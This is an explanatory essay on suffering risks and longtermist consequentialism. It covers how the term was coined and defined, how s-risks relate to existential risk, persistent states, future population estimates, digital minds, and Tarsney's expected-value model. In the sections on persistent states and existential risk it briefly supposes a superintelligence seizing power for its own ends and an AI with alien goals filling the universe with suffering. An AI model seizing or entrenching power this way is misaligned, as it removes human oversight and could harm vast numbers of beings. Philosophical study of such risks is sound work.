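# Suffering risks and long-termist consequentialism: what s-risk reduction prioritises and why

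## What s-risks are and how consequentialists come to care about them

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of events that would cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale, meaning an amount that is large even compared with all the other suffering we should expect in the future. One much-discussed hypothetical example is a civilisation that settles many planets and runs immense numbers of computer-based minds as cheap labour, without noticing or caring that they feel pain. The people who write about s-risks think such outcomes are likely enough and bad enough that anyone who wants the long-term future to go well should make reducing them a priority. Many of these writers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of helping others.

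### The moral background

Sentience is the capacity for subjective experience, including experiences that feel good or bad. Suffering is experience that feels bad, and DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* narrows the concern to suffering that is intense and involuntary. Humans and many other animals suffer. Philosophers dispute whether a digital mind, one that runs on a computer, could suffer too. In *S-risks*, Daniel (2017) reports that most current views in the philosophy of mind allow for it in principle. Baumann (2017) points out that nobody has a reliable way to detect sentience in systems very unlike brains. It is therefore very uncertain whose suffering counts, apart from any uncertainty about what will happen in the future.

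Consequentialism is the view that actions are right or wrong according to how good or bad their consequences are. A consequentialist deciding whether to lie considers what the lie will lead to, while someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself has a reason not to lie that doesn't depend on the consequences. Consequentialists also need a theory of which consequences are good. Classical utilitarianism, the best-known such theory, counts happiness as good and suffering as bad and adds them up across everyone.

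Consequentialists come to care about the future because they add up the value of lives. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value does not depend on when someone lives it or on whether that person exists yet. On these assumptions, a future with far more people than the present matters far more than the present does.

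Since nobody knows which future will come about, consequentialists usually compare actions by expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-a-hundred chance that a million beings suffer then counts the same as the certainty that ten thousand do. Probability here means the confidence a reasonable person should have given the available evidence. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may contain a hungry lion. Even if the cave is in fact empty, entering it is unsafe for someone who can't tell.

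When the stakes are very large, small changes in probability carry great expected value. Bostrom takes a deliberately low figure of 10^16 possible future human lives and calculates the value of cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point. That is a reduction of one in a hundred million, which is worth 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom was writing about extinction and comparable losses, but the same calculation applies to futures full of suffering. A future with 10^16 miserable lives would likewise be an enormous evil, so a consequentialist has the same kind of reason to care about a small change in its probability.

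Many people distrust arguments in which a huge stake makes up for a tiny chance, such as Pascal's wager, which holds that even a slight possibility of hell is reason enough to live religiously. Baumann and Daniel both answer that the case for reducing s-risks doesn't depend on such reasoning, because the probability of s-risks is not tiny. Whether it is tiny is an empirical question that expected-value calculations cannot settle.

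The Oxford collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) describes longtermism as the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the most important moral tasks we face today. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a stronger view, strong longtermism, which Thornley's *Summary* describes as the claim that the impact of our actions on the far future is their most important feature. They defend both an axiological version, on which far-future effects do most to determine how good our options are, and a deontic version, on which those effects do most to determine what we ought to do.

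*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) separates claims about value from claims about duty because it explicitly does not assume consequentialism. Consequentialists can move directly from "this is best" to "we ought to do this", but others need a further argument. Greaves and MacAskill think they can supply one that many non-consequentialists will accept. *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (Heikkinen, 2022) disputes this. Anti-aggregative views hold that, at least in some cases, many small claims cannot together outweigh one person's serious claim. These views therefore seem to rule out adding up tiny chances of benefit across an enormous future population. Non-consequentialists can also care about s-risks, but consequentialists reach that concern more directly.

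### How the idea got its name

The idea goes back to Brian Tomasik's essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019). Tomasik asked how spreading into space would change the total amount of suffering, whereas enthusiasts for space settlement tended to ask how humanity could survive and spread. Tomasik put the probability at about 70% that colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced. This figure is a personal judgement with no model behind it. It also ignores happiness, so a reader could accept it and still think such a future good on the whole. Tomasik advised working to make an intergalactic future more humane if it happens, and leaving it to others to make sure that it happens. The essay does not recommend trying to keep humanity on Earth.

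David Althaus and Lukas Gloor built on this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They complained that discussion of humanity's future kept returning to extinction and utopia, as if survival guaranteed a good outcome. They credit Tomasik with having "essentially coined" the term s-risk, and mention that Bostrom had already written of a "hyper-existential catastrophe". But the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund*, a 2018 announcement of a fund for work on s-risks, credits Gloor with helping to coin the term.

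Max Daniel introduced the idea to a general audience of effective altruists in Boston in 2017, using a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. A woman called Greta is an uploaded mind inside a small household device. When she refuses to serve as a virtual butler, her operator speeds up her time so that she experiences months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. One mind suffering this way is not an s-risk, but software is easy to copy, so the same treatment could be inflicted on a very large number of such minds. Daniel told the story partly for this reason, and partly because the operator has no wish to hurt Greta and only wants her to comply.

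### Two definitions

Daniel's talk defined s-risks as risks of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Althaus and Gloor's article first used much the same definition. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group called the Foundational Research Institute at the time of the talk, later replaced it, and both texts now open with a definition that requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering. The Alignment Forum's reference entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, still uses the older definition.

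The absolute definition, which bases its threshold on Earth's history, has the advantage that the threshold is fixed and doesn't depend on forecasts, although estimating it would mean judging how much wild animals have suffered over hundreds of millions of years. This definition excludes many dystopias. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* notes that an entrenched global dictatorship would be terrible but would qualify as an s-risk only if the suffering reached an astronomical scale, for instance by spreading to other planets.

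The absolute definition is too broad. In a 2022 comment on MichaelA's *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020), Gloor gave the example of a galaxy-wide utopia in which people still get a headache now and then. With enough headaches, the total suffering would exceed all that Earth has ever seen. (Daniel's word "severe" would exclude the headaches, but the version most people quoted had dropped it.) Calling that future an s-risk suggests that someone ought to prevent it, which nobody had meant, and Gloor reports that readers found this off-putting. Gloor also wanted to change the definition because s-risks in general look unimportant when the label covers cases that even people strongly focused on suffering would not bother with.

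Readers had objected along these lines in 2018, when the Effective Altruism Foundation announced its fund. They cited an example from Althaus and Gloor's article, in which an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. One commenter called this "a pretty amazing outcome". The proportion is one unhappy being in ten billion, or less than one person in today's world. Yet 10^25 is about a hundred trillion times the number of humans ever born. A member of the fund's team replied that the foundation was already considering changing the definition to cover only the few per cent of scenarios that account for most of the future's expected suffering.

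The relative definition measures significance by comparing each source of suffering with the total we should expect. That total includes only "action-relevant" suffering, which excludes misery in distant parts of the universe that we can never reach. If those regions were full of misery and we counted it, it would dwarf anything that could happen here, and no event within our influence would ever be significant.

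Althaus and Gloor kept the example of the 10^25 unhappy beings when they changed the definition, but it fits the new definition less well. If a future with 10^35 *unhappy* beings, each suffering about as much, has just a 1% chance of happening, the expected number is 10^33, a hundred million times as many as in the example. Whether the example still describes an s-risk therefore depends on how likely we think far worse futures are.

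| Case | Absolute definition | Relative definition |
|---|---|---|
| Severe suffering across many planets | Yes | Yes, on most forecasts |
| Galactic utopia with occasional headaches | Yes, unless the suffering must be severe | No, unless we expect almost no other suffering |
| 10^25 unhappy beings among 10^35 happy ones | Yes | Depends on how likely much worse futures are |
| Dictatorship that never leaves Earth | Only if it lasts long enough | Probably not, if we expect space settlement |

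This dependence on forecasts troubled another commenter on the fund's announcement, who asked what "relative to expected future suffering" could mean. It makes more sense to compare suffering with and without the event, and to ask whether the difference is large relative to the expected total. The phrase cannot mean that the event would raise expected suffering well above its present level, because the expectation already includes any catastrophe that is almost certain to happen. Such a catastrophe would barely raise the figure when it occurred, so the most certain disasters would not count.

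Even so, whether an event counts as an s-risk can depend on how likely a different event is. Suppose event A has an even chance of happening and would bring 100 units of suffering, while event B has a one-in-a-million chance and would bring a million units. We should expect 50 units from A and 1 from B, or 51 in all, so A's 100 units are clearly significant by comparison. Now someone discovers that B's chance is really one in ten. The expected total rises to 100,050 units, A's 100 units are only about a thousandth of that, and A stops being an s-risk although nothing about A has changed. This is tolerable in a label meant to sort priorities, since priorities do shift when a bigger problem turns up, but it is strange in a description of a kind of event.

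A more serious charge is that the relative definition builds the conclusion into the term. If s-risks are by definition large sources of future suffering, it follows trivially that someone who wants less future suffering should attend to them. Gloor nearly grants this, writing that under the new definition s-risks are unlikely to be negligible for most longtermist views "as they are defined". But Gloor adds that they may still be negligible in practice for people without a strong focus on suffering, if very bad futures are really unlikely or nobody can find a promising way to prevent them.

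Daniel had already warned against this shortcut, using a deliberately flawed argument: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, s-risks are the worst risks, and therefore the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. The argument fails because "worst" covers only how many beings suffer and how badly. Ranking a risk as a priority also requires knowing how probable it is, how tractable (whether effort would reduce it) and how neglected (how few people already work on it). A risk with no chance of happening, or one nobody can do anything about, deserves no effort however bad it would be.

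The charge seems to me fair against anyone who treats the definition as an argument, but harmless otherwise. The definition ranks a source of suffering only against other future suffering, so even the largest source can still be small if the total is small. We need evidence to judge how much suffering the future will contain and whether anything will reduce it.

### S-risks and existential risks

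An existential risk, in Bostrom's sense, threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to permanently destroy most of its potential. The category includes extinction risks, in which humanity dies out, as well as risks that humanity survives but stagnates forever, or reaches technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed form.

Bostrom sorts risks on a grid by scope and severity. Scope is the size of the population at risk, and runs from a single person to all future generations. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which covers death and a permanent, drastic fall in the quality of life. The loss of a hair is personal and imperceptible, a fatal car crash is personal and crushing, and a genocide is crushing but wider in scope. Existential risks are crushing and affect all, or almost all, future generations. Bostrom also marked one level beyond these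 on each axis, "cosmic" scope and "hellish" severity, in brackets and without an example.

Daniel places s-risks on a grid that classifies risks by scope and severity. Their scope could extend beyond humanity's descendants to all sentient life in the universe. They are more severe than extinction because they add things that are bad in themselves, while extinction only removes what is good. Being tortured for the rest of one's life is arguably worse than dying in a crash, and Daniel roughly compares an s-risk to factory farming on a much larger scale. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018) introduces the subject through the same grid, by keeping a risk's scope fixed and raising its severity to hellish.

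On this grid, s-risks look like the far end of existential risk, and Daniel introduced them as a subclass of it. Many s-risks do fit that description. For example, ignoranceprior and colleagues describe a universe that an AI with alien goals has filled with severe suffering, which would also have destroyed humanity's potential. But the grid covers only what happens to the victims, not what else the same future contains. A later note to Daniel's talk describes a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Anyone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard humanity's potential as fulfilled, and would then count this future as an s-risk but not an existential risk.

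A clearer case is Althaus and Gloor's example of an s-risk, a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones. It is plainly an s-risk by the absolute definition, but it is hardly an existential risk, because such a future keeps nearly all of its potential. Althaus and Gloor concede only that some potential is lost in a weak sense, since things would be better still if the unhappy beings were happy too. Conversely, an extinction that leaves an empty universe is an existential catastrophe with no suffering in it.

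MichaelA therefore describes s-risks and existential risks as overlapping categories, neither of which contains the other, and adds that the size of the overlap depends on one's values. On a view that puts enough weight on suffering, anything short of its near-complete abolition might count as a failure of humanity's potential, and then every s-risk would be an existential risk. Because "potential" means potential for something good, two people can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

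### The argument in three premises

None of this shows that reducing s-risks should come first. DiGiovanni, drawing on earlier statements by Baumann and Gloor, finds that arguments for that conclusion have generally relied on three premises:

1. We ought to focus on influencing the long-term future, because (a) this could affect a large majority of the beings that matter morally, and (b) we can feasibly make a predictable, positive difference to them.
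2. We have a fundamental moral responsibility to reduce the intense suffering we should expect, and several credible moral views place this among the top longtermist priorities.
3. Once we allow for tractability, the most effective way to reduce long-term intense suffering is to aim at avoiding its worst plausible outcomes.

The first premise is longtermism, which combines a moral claim (a) with a factual claim (b). Defenders of (b) often appeal to persistent states, which are conditions we should expect to last extremely long once the world enters them. The second premise draws mostly on suffering-focused ethics, the family of views that give reducing intense suffering more weight than creating happiness, but DiGiovanni words it so that people with other views can accept it too. The third premise is a claim about strategy.

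A reader can reject any of these premises. Someone who cares about future beings but doubts that we can influence the far future has reason to work on the suffering of people and animals alive now. Someone who thinks we can influence it, but that a vast and flourishing civilisation would be worth a good deal of misery, may put preventing extinction first. Someone who accepts the first two premises could still prefer making ordinary futures a little less painful to guarding against rare and terrible ones.

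## How a lasting state of the world comes to affect an astronomical number of beings

DiGiovanni's first premise requires that something we do now predictably affects most of the beings who will ever matter morally. Ordinary good deeds don't do this. Someone who dug a village well in the year 1000 made life easier there for several generations, but nobody could have foreseen how the well would affect people in the year 2000. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill call the general form of this doubt the washing-out hypothesis. It holds that if we compare how good we should expect the world to be at each later time under two different actions, the gap shrinks so fast that most of the total difference lies in the near future.

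If the gap halves every fifty years, for example, all the later effects of an action add up to about 72 years' worth of the initial gap, whether the future lasts a thousand years or a trillion. The size of the future would then give us no extra reason to care about it. The hypothesis is only about expected effects. An action's actual effects may last forever, but the further ahead we look, the less able we are to predict whether they will be good or bad.

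Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of some decisions fade over time. Their argument requires only one kind of action whose effects don't fade, and they find it in actions that help determine which lasting state the world settles into.

### Steady states and persistent states

A steady state is a condition of the world whose broad features stay the same while individuals come and go. Here, those features are who holds power, which values prevail and how beings are treated. Factory farming is a small example. A chicken raised for meat lives for a few weeks, so new birds keep arriving in the same sheds, and whoever establishes or abolishes the system affects all of them. The total harm keeps growing for as long as the system lasts, even though each bird's short life limits the harm to that bird.

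Greaves and MacAskill define a persistent state more formally. They take S to be the set of all exact arrangements the world could be in at one instant, so that history is a path through S. A persistent state is a subset A of S such that, given how the universe works, a world in A can be expected to stay in A for an extremely long time. They don't specify a number of years. Much can change while the world stays in A, because A contains many different arrangements. For example, humanity's existence is a persistent state on their account, though human life has changed radically. But a steady state that we should expect to collapse within a century is not persistent.

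In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) compare the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green. The wind rolls the ball back and forth, and a small push makes no difference to where it will be an hour later. But if the ball drops into a hole, it stays there, so a push that changes which hole it drops into has a lasting effect.

An action can have lasting effects under the following conditions. There must be at least two persistent states of the world, one much better than the other. The world must not yet be in either, but must be able to settle into one of them in the foreseeable future. The action must also change the odds between them, and it must be something we can do now. If these conditions hold, the expected difference in value between acting and not acting lasts as long as the two states do.

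Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, breaks the value of trying to bring about a better state of the world into four factors. *Importance* is how much better that state is than its alternative at any given time. *Tractability* is how much we can change the odds of bringing it about. *Persistence* is how long the better state would last if we brought it about, and *complement persistence* is how long the alternative would last if we didn't. Complement persistence is easy to overlook. If campaigners end a cruel practice in 2100 that would have ended in 2110 anyway, they prevent only ten years of it, even if the ban is permanent.

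The standard pair of persistent states is human extinction and human survival. Extinction lasts simply because an extinct species does not come back. S-risks usually need a different pair, in which both futures are populated but one contains far more suffering. Greaves and MacAskill suggest futures controlled by an artificial superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Such a system might have seized power for its own ends, or a dictator might have handed power over to it. Either way, they expect it could keep power for as long as civilisation lasts. They also expect these futures to be populous. More resources help with almost any goal, which gives the ruler a motive to settle other stars. A large workforce also helps, so it matters greatly, morally, whether the workers can suffer.

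The evidence for this second kind of pair is weaker. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, regard existential catastrophes as an exception to the rule that the far future is hard to influence, because each has a clear mechanism that makes it permanent. They think most other proposals for improving the far future depend on much more speculative reasoning about long causal chains. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes the more hopeful position that other events can also have effects that persist on astronomical timescales. Some s-risks are also existential catastrophes, so the stronger argument applies to them if the mechanism holds, but the others need a separate argument.

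### How many beings there could be

How much a persistent state matters depends on how many beings live in it. Greaves and MacAskill take their figures from *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021), which multiplies an estimate of how long civilisation lasts by an estimate of how many lives each century can support.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Total lives |
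|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

For comparison, about 10^11 people have lived so far. Even the smallest figure is a thousand times larger.

To estimate the number of future lives on Earth, Newberry assumes that humanity lasts a million years, which is about what the lifespans of other mammal species suggest. The number of lives per century comes from the United Nations' projection of 11 billion people in 2100. Newberry reports that most estimates of the risk that we destroy ourselves in the next hundred years lie between 1% and 20%. This risk hardly affects the result, because even a 50% chance of having no future would only halve the expected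 number of lives.

The Sun will shine steadily for about another five billion years, and Newberry's Solar System estimate takes roughly half of that as the average duration. The Sun's total output is about two billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If sunlight limits population and the Earth can support 10^10 people, a civilisation that captured all of the Sun's output could support about 2 × 10^19. The durations in the two Solar System rows differ only because of rounding, since the calculation behind both uses 25 million centuries.

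For the Milky Way, Newberry uses the time until stars largely stop forming, some ten trillion years from now. The average of the possible durations is about half of this, and Newberry halves it again to allow for the chance that space itself is unstable. The number of lives per century should be the Solar System's number multiplied by the number of stars in the galaxy, which is at least 100 billion. That product is above 10^30, but Newberry gives 10^25, and Greaves and MacAskill repeat it. The biological Milky Way row is therefore about a hundred thousand times too low by its own method. The digital row does not have this problem.

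All these figures are for a civilisation that supports as many beings as its resources allow. A civilisation with enough sunlight for 10^19 people might not want that many.

The largest scenarios still account for almost all of the expected number of lives. Suppose someone is 99% confident that humanity will never leave the Earth and gives the remaining 1% to the Solar System scenario. The Solar System then contributes 10^25 expected lives and the Earth about 10^14, or one hundred-billionth of the total. Greaves and MacAskill make the same point with the galaxy, where a 0.01% credence in biological settlement contributes 10^32 expected lives, so how we divide our remaining confidence among smaller futures barely changes the total.

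The expected number of future beings depends on our confidence in the futures we know least about, so it is hard to make a case for a lower number and also hard to trust the estimate. Greaves and MacAskill therefore test their argument on three figures. Their main estimate is 10^24 future lives, which they consider too low. Their low estimate of 10^18 corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of the biological Solar System scenario, with no chance of anything larger. Their restricted estimate of 10^14 excludes space settlement and digital minds. Greaves and colleagues also arrive at 10^14, by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives on Earth for a billion years at ten billion people per century.

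Newberry also considers a very sceptical reader who gives the Solar System a one in 10,000 chance, rules out the rest of the galaxy and expects only a trillionth of future resources to go to digital minds. Newberry reports that this reader should still expect 10^28 lives. Multiplying the stated inputs gives only about 10^23, which is still a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived.

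The Solar System scenario has 10^13 times as many lives as the Earth scenario, so it will also contain more suffering unless the miserable share of its population is more than 10^13 times smaller. A civilisation that can settle other planets might be far better than ours at preventing pain, but a reduction that large would be extraordinary. Weighting by the probability of settlement lowers the required reduction in proportion, so at 1% the share would still have to be more than a hundred billion times smaller.

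### How far the figures depend on digital minds

Three of the six rows apply only if computers can host minds with experiences. To estimate the number of such minds, Newberry assumes that each needs about as much power as a human brain, roughly 20 watts, and that 1% of the available sunlight goes to running them. On Earth this yields about 10^14 minds at a time, ten thousand times the projected human population. The same assumptions give 10^23 for the Solar System.

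If no computer can be conscious, these three rows do not count, and the largest remaining number is for biological people spread across the galaxy. That future also becomes harder to reach. Greaves and MacAskill note that digital beings would survive long journeys between stars more easily than living bodies, so a civilisation that settles the galaxy may well do it by sending machines, which on this assumption could not suffer.

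Uncertainty about consciousness reduces the expected number much less. A 1% credence that digital minds would be conscious reduces 10^45 expected lives to 10^43, given the rest of the scenario. Tarsney questions whether multiplying by the credence is the right way to treat this uncertainty. Whether a machine has experiences seems to be a question of fact, and multiplying by the probability is the usual way to handle uncertainty about facts. But the uncertainty also resembles uncertainty about what matters morally, and philosophers disagree about whether averaging is the right response to that.

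For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, forecasters and digital minds specialists. They counted as digital minds only conscious systems that could be benefited or harmed at least about as much as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that one will have been created was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

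Caviola and Saad also asked respondents how fast the population would grow if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system created by 2040. They measured growth by welfare capacity, meaning the total capacity of these minds to be benefited or harmed. The median respondent expected digital minds to match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one, and of a trillion humans within ten. One reason respondents gave is that training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever can create one such mind can soon run many. A trillion human-sized minds is about a hundredth of Newberry's capacity for the Earth, and reaching that number would not require space settlement.

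Respondents differed widely around these medians. The mean time to a trillion was nearly 500 years, even excluding those who answered that it would never happen. Respondents also did not agree on whether digital minds would fare well or badly overall, although they leaned slightly towards well. Some expected designers to build in well-being, while others feared neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already took digital minds seriously. The survey is reasonable evidence that informed people do not treat the digital rows as fantasy. It is much weaker evidence of how many such minds there will be, and very little evidence of how many would suffer.

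### What a lasting state adds up to

The number of beings harmed by a bad steady state depends on four quantities. Let n be the number of lives per century and f the share that are miserable, meaning dominated by severe suffering. Let r be the exit rate, the chance per century that the state ends, and T the maximum number of centuries it could last.

If the exit rate is constant, the probability that the state still exists after t centuries is e^(−rt). With r at 0.1%, for instance, the state has a 90% chance of lasting 100 centuries and a 37% chance of lasting 1,000. Each century in the state adds n·f miserable lives, so the expected number added around time t is n·f·e^(−rt). Summing over all times from 0 to T gives

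expected miserable lives = n·f·∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = n·f·(1 − e^(−rT))/r

When the state can't end before T, r is zero and the formula reduces to n·f·T. When T is much longer than 1/r, the formula approaches n·f/r, because 1/r is the average number of centuries before the state ends.

If one in a million of the Solar System's 10^19 lives per century is miserable, there are 10^13 miserable lives every century, about a hundred times the number of humans who have ever lived. Most people would still call this a very good society. If it lasts 10^8 centuries without an exit, the total is 10^21 miserable lives. With an exit rate of 0.1% per century, the expected total never gets much above 10^16, however long the Sun lasts.

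| Exit rate per century | Average time in the state, out of 10^8 centuries | Expected miserable lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^8 centuries | 10^21 |
| One in a hundred million | 6 × 10^7 centuries | 6 × 10^20 |
| One in a million | 10^6 centuries | 10^19 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 10^16 |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 10^15 |

A state with a 0.1% chance of ending each century would last 100,000 years on average, so it would seem permanent to anyone living in it. Yet that small chance reduces the total to a hundred-thousandth of what it would be if the state never ended.

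Suppose we can lower the chance of entering this state by one in a million, and that the alternative is a society of the same size without the misery. If the state has no exit, this reduction prevents 10^15 miserable lives in expectation. With a 0.1% exit rate, it prevents 10^10, which is more than the number of people alive today. If the state could last only one century, the reduction would prevent 10^7.

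The totals are much smaller if humanity stays on Earth. With 10^10 lives per century and the same share of misery, there are 10,000 miserable lives per century. Over the million years in Newberry's table, they add up to 10^8 if the state never ends, so a one-in-a-million cut prevents 100. With a 0.1% exit rate, it prevents about 10. Persistence multiplies the number of miserable lives in each century, so the total stays comparatively small unless the population is large or the miserable share is much larger.

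The calculation also assumes that a world that avoids the bad state stays out of it. If the world could enter it later, at a rate q per century, avoiding it at the start partly just postpones the problem. The difference between starting inside the state and starting outside it then shrinks at the combined rate r + q, and the long-run cap becomes n·f/(r + q). With an exit rate of 0.1% and an entry rate of 0.9%, keeping the world out at the start prevents 10^15 miserable lives, rather than the 10^16 it would prevent if the world could not enter the state later. This example shows the effect of what Tarsney calls complement persistence. If the better society would also contain some misery, f should be the difference between the two societies' shares of miserable lives.

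Misery within a civilisation can end without conditions improving, because the civilisation can go extinct. Anyone who expects humanity to destroy itself soon should therefore expect any such misery to be short-lived. A high estimate of extinction risk lowers the expected harm from a lasting s-risk, just as it lowers the expected benefit of a lasting good future.

A harder problem is that nobody knows the exit rate, r. Suppose we are 99% confident that it is 0.1% per century and give a 1% chance to the state lasting until the Sun dies. The expected number of miserable lives is then about 10^19, a thousand times the figure from the 0.1% rate alone. As with population, nearly all of the expected number comes from the extreme case. Anyone who dismisses the concern because bad states probably end must therefore be extremely confident that none of them would last for hundreds of millions of years.

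Even a one-in-a-million reduction may be hard to achieve. Estimates of its cost vary enormously, and the published ones concern existential risk in general. Greaves and MacAskill think that a billion dollars of well-targeted work on artificial intelligence could cut the risk of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000, which puts the cost of a one-in-a-million reduction at 100 million dollars or less. Tarsney's deliberately pessimistic figure puts it at 50 trillion dollars. The formula measures only what is at stake, not whether a given sum of money changes the probability at all.

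### Lives and years of life

Counting lives works well when lives are about as long as ours. Newberry in effect treats a population of 11 billion as 11 billion lives per century, which is right if people live for about a hundred years. Future beings might live much longer, especially if they run on computers and can move to new hardware when the old wears out.

In a hypothetical society of 10^19 beings, one in a million is miserable at any time. If each being lives for a hundred years, 10^13 miserable lives begin every century. If each lives for a million years, only 10^9 do, because beings are replaced ten thousand times less often. Counting lives would therefore show a ten-thousandfold reduction, even though just as many beings are suffering at every moment and nothing has improved for them except that they die less often.

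Counting years of life avoids this mistake. In both societies 10^13 beings are miserable at any time, so each century contains 10^15 years of misery. The formula still works if n is the number of life-years per century, and the worked example then gives 10^23 years of misery without an exit and 10^18 with an exit rate of 0.1%. Counting years also gives the right total when the state ends partway through a being's life and its suffering stops.

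Very large or very fast minds are also hard to count. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) mentions the possibility that the far future contains a single individual that spans the galaxy. Counting lives would treat it as one individual, and counting calendar years would treat a year of its suffering as one year, which seems wrong if it can suffer far more than a human. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than ours may experience a thousand years in one calendar year, and respondents in Caviola and Saad's survey asked which of these durations matters for welfare. Newberry expresses all figures in "human-life-equivalents" and explicitly assumes that this unit will still make sense over cosmic timescales. Counting experienced years is a workable version of the same idea for minds fairly like ours, but no one has shown how to convert the experience of a galaxy-sized mind into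 human lives.

### Tarsney's model of the epistemic challenge

The formula shows what follows if a state lasts, but we may not know which of our actions would have lasting effects. Tarsney models this uncertainty and asks whether work on the far future still does more good than the best spending on the present.

The model compares two ways of spending a million dollars. Tarsney estimates that spending it on public health in poor countries would yield 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to a year of healthy life or a longer period in worse health. Spending it on existential risk reduction slightly raises the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now.

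Tarsney chooses a very low estimate of how much a million dollars could raise humanity's chance of survival. If all of humanity worked only on reducing the risks to its survival for the next thousand years, it could surely raise that chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the hours available in that period. If every hour contributes equally, the money raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10^−14. The true effect is probably much larger, since the earliest efforts usually achieve the most and hardly anyone works on these risks now.

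After the first thousand years, our influence lasts until an "exogenous nullifying event", after which it no longer matters what we did. If our work saves civilisation, a later catastrophe may destroy it anyway. If civilisation dies out, another intelligent species may evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, so that our failure stops making a difference. Tarsney assumes that such events have a constant combined rate r per year, so the probability that our influence survives after t years is e^(−rt). Many people expect the risk of catastrophe to fall once humanity has spread to other stars, but Tarsney leaves this out to make the test harder for longtermism.

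In one version of the model, humanity starts to settle other stars in a thousand years and spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The settled region is a growing sphere, so its volume, and with it roughly the number of stars, increases with the cube of time. The expected value of the work on existential risk is

EV = p × ∫ (v_e + v_s × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the change in probability, v_e is the value produced on Earth each year, v_s is the value produced each year around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. Tarsney assumes an average of 300 million people per star, about a thirty-billionth of what Newberry thinks the Sun could support. The integral runs until the last stars burn out, but that end date makes almost no difference.

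In the other version, humanity never leaves the Solar System and the value per year stays constant for 500 million years. The formula is the same as the one for miserable lives, with value per year in place of n·f.

The table shows how much good the work on existential risk does for every unit of good done by the health spending. A figure above 1 means the work on existential risk does more good.

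| Nullifying events per year | With settlement of other stars | Without settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 4.4 trillion | 1.2 |

With space settlement, work on existential risk does more good than the health spending if the rate is below about 0.000135 per year, or one event in 7,400 years. Tarsney considers this plausible but far from obvious. Without settlement, the rate must be below 0.000000012 per year, or one event in about 83 million years. The chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone exceed this. Even if no such event ever happens, the work on existential risk is only six times as good as the health spending in the case without settlement.

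The columns differ because settlement lets the population grow. Without settlement, a rate ten times lower makes our influence last ten times longer and do about ten times as much good. With settlement, the extra years are also the most populous, so over much of the range the same reduction makes the work up to 10,000 times as valuable. At one event per 100,000 years, 99% of the value arrives within the first million years, so the benefits need not stretch over trillions of years.

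The Earthbound result depends heavily on the pessimistic inputs. If spending a million dollars raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the Solar System comes to produce a hundred times as much value per year as the Earth does today, the threshold rises to 0.006 events per year, which humanity could meet without leaving the Solar System.

Tarsney also argues against choosing a single value for each unknown, and instead assigns small probabilities to the favourable cases. A one-in-a-thousand chance of settlement, combined with a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events are then no more frequent than one in a million years, is enough to make the work on existential risk 47 times as good as the health spending. If we add a one-in-a-million chance that settlers surround stars with computers full of happy minds, the ratio rises above 100 billion. Expected value therefore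 still favours longtermism. But on some reasonable views of the world, almost all of that value depends on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10^−18 or less, so people who refuse to act on such tiny probabilities can reject the conclusion.

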